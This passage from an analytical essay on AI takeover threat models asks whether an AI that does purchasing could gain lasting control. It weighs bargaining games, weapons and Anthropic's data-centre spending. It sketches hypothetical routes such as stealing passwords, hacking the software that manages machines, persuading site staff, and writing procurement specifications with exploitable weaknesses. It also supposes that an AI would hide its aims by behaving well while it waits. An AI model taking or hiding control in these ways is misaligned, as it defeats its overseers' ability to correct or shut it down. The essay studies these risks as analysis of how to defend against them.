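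Thompson then assumes people are in a weaker position and finds that they often still avoid the worst outcome. If several AI systems compete for human output, people can leave the greediest. A single patient AI that nobody can escape would take only part of what people make, because taking everything would leave it with less in future. If an AI has no long-term stake in people, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, so the AI has to pay in advance for anything extra. The worst outcome requires both a short-sighted AI and people who can neither punish nor escape it.

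These last results depend on the AI wanting something that people make. A self-sufficient AI would not need human output, so threatening to withhold it would have no effect. Thompson's optimism is therefore more convincing for the period when people still do much of the physical work.

### Weapons and force

Lasting control also requires defeating anyone who tries to take it back, and the means to do that aren't sold through ordinary commercial channels. Governments license the makers of heavy weapons and usually choose who may buy from them. Critch's fast story is weakest on this point. In it, deadly drones visit some national leaders to encourage them to give up nuclear weapons, but Critch doesn't explain how the software organisations got the drones or why no army responded.

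An AI might still get some of what it needed from civilian suppliers. Small drones, vehicles and robots have many peaceful uses, and an AI could buy the parts separately. Such equipment might be enough to threaten individuals or guard a building, but it would not hold a data centre against a national army, which could also cut the power lines.

A better reply is that an AI might not need to own any weapons. Police and courts protect companies' property, even when AI makes all of a company's decisions. On the second route, the state would defend the factories until officials decided to stop, which might be too late. A government might also build the force itself by automating its own army. An AI would then need to gain control of that army, which it might do by hacking or persuasion but could not do by buying things.

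### People are already paying for the buildout

Several of these objections matter less if people build the hardware anyway. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), citing Fortune, adds that the commitments run to 2045. Hindustan Times lists the largest suppliers:

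| Supplier | Anthropic's commitments |
|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion |
| Google | About $121 billion |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Amazon | About $110 billion |

The $895 billion would pay for about 22 campuses like Abilene, which was estimated earlier to cost $40 billion. The comparison is loose because much of the money is for leases and services over many years. The total is nearly seven times the $132 billion that Anthropic had in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so paying it depends on future revenue and borrowing. OpenAI had announced more than $1 trillion of infrastructure obligations by November 2025, according to WTOP News.

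This spending largely answers the objection about money. Nobody has to deceive a bank to get an AI's hardware financed, because Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone have agreed to finance $63 billion of chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will lease. The spending also weakens the objections about sellers and visibility, since the suppliers have already signed contracts and the projects are public.

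Buying skill matters less to the takeover argument if people are going to pay for the data centres, because an AI could then end up surrounded by hardware without being good at procurement. To take over, it would need to gain control of assets that other people own, and data-centre deals spread ownership widely. In Anthropic's $63 billion deal, a newly created company buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. An AI running on that equipment would have to get past the owner, the building's operator and the power supplier, or persuade them all not to interfere.

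An AI could take control of existing hardware by stealing passwords, breaking into the software that manages the machines, or winning over the few people who run a site. Anthropic expected its $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas and New York to create 2,400 construction jobs but only about 800 permanent ones. An AI that waited until construction ended would need fewer people to cooperate at first, although it would still depend on the much larger workforce that makes spare parts.

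Procurement could still help an AI prepare for a takeover. Buyers help decide who operates a data centre, where its power comes from and which software controls its cooling. A misaligned AI buyer could favour sites with their own power plants, or a control system with a weakness it knew how to exploit. Each choice could look reasonable, and the company would pay for it. An employer might therefore need to worry more about the specifications an AI buyer writes than about money going missing.

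### If AI can buy before it can build

AI will probably manage most purchasing well before robots can replace most physical labour. How long this gap lasts depends largely on robots and tacit knowledge. Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI suggests the gap could last less than ten years, while Lee's median forecast suggests several decades. Critch's dates of 2030 to 2040 for the gradual route are much closer to Cotra's.

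Better purchasing would shorten the gap only a little. If building the necessary factories took ten years and coordination accounted for 10% of that time, even instant coordination would save only one year. AI-directed human labour could raise production much sooner, but the AI would still depend on people.

During the gap, an AI that seized control openly would need the cooperation of people it had just turned against. One that wanted lasting control would therefore have reason to wait and behave well, so years of honest purchasing are weaker evidence of good aims than they seem. A less patient or less capable AI might act early and fail. That would warn people while they still ran the power stations, and organizations using such AIs would learn something from every diverted order they caught.

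People could also waste the time between AI becoming able to buy resources and becoming able to take over. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop investing in human skills that AI will soon replace. If firms hire no junior buyers for ten years, few people will be able to do the purchasing when someone wants to switch the AI off. The cost of punishment in Thompson's game would then rise each year, even if the AI did not change.

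The order of automation therefore matters more than Critch's argument suggests. If robots replaced factory workers while people still did the buying, the buyers could cut off the factories' supply of parts by cancelling orders. If AI does the buying instead, the people who do the building can refuse to work, but they may not know that they should. An electrician wiring a substation has no reason to ask which agent placed the order, and the work could pass every safety check.
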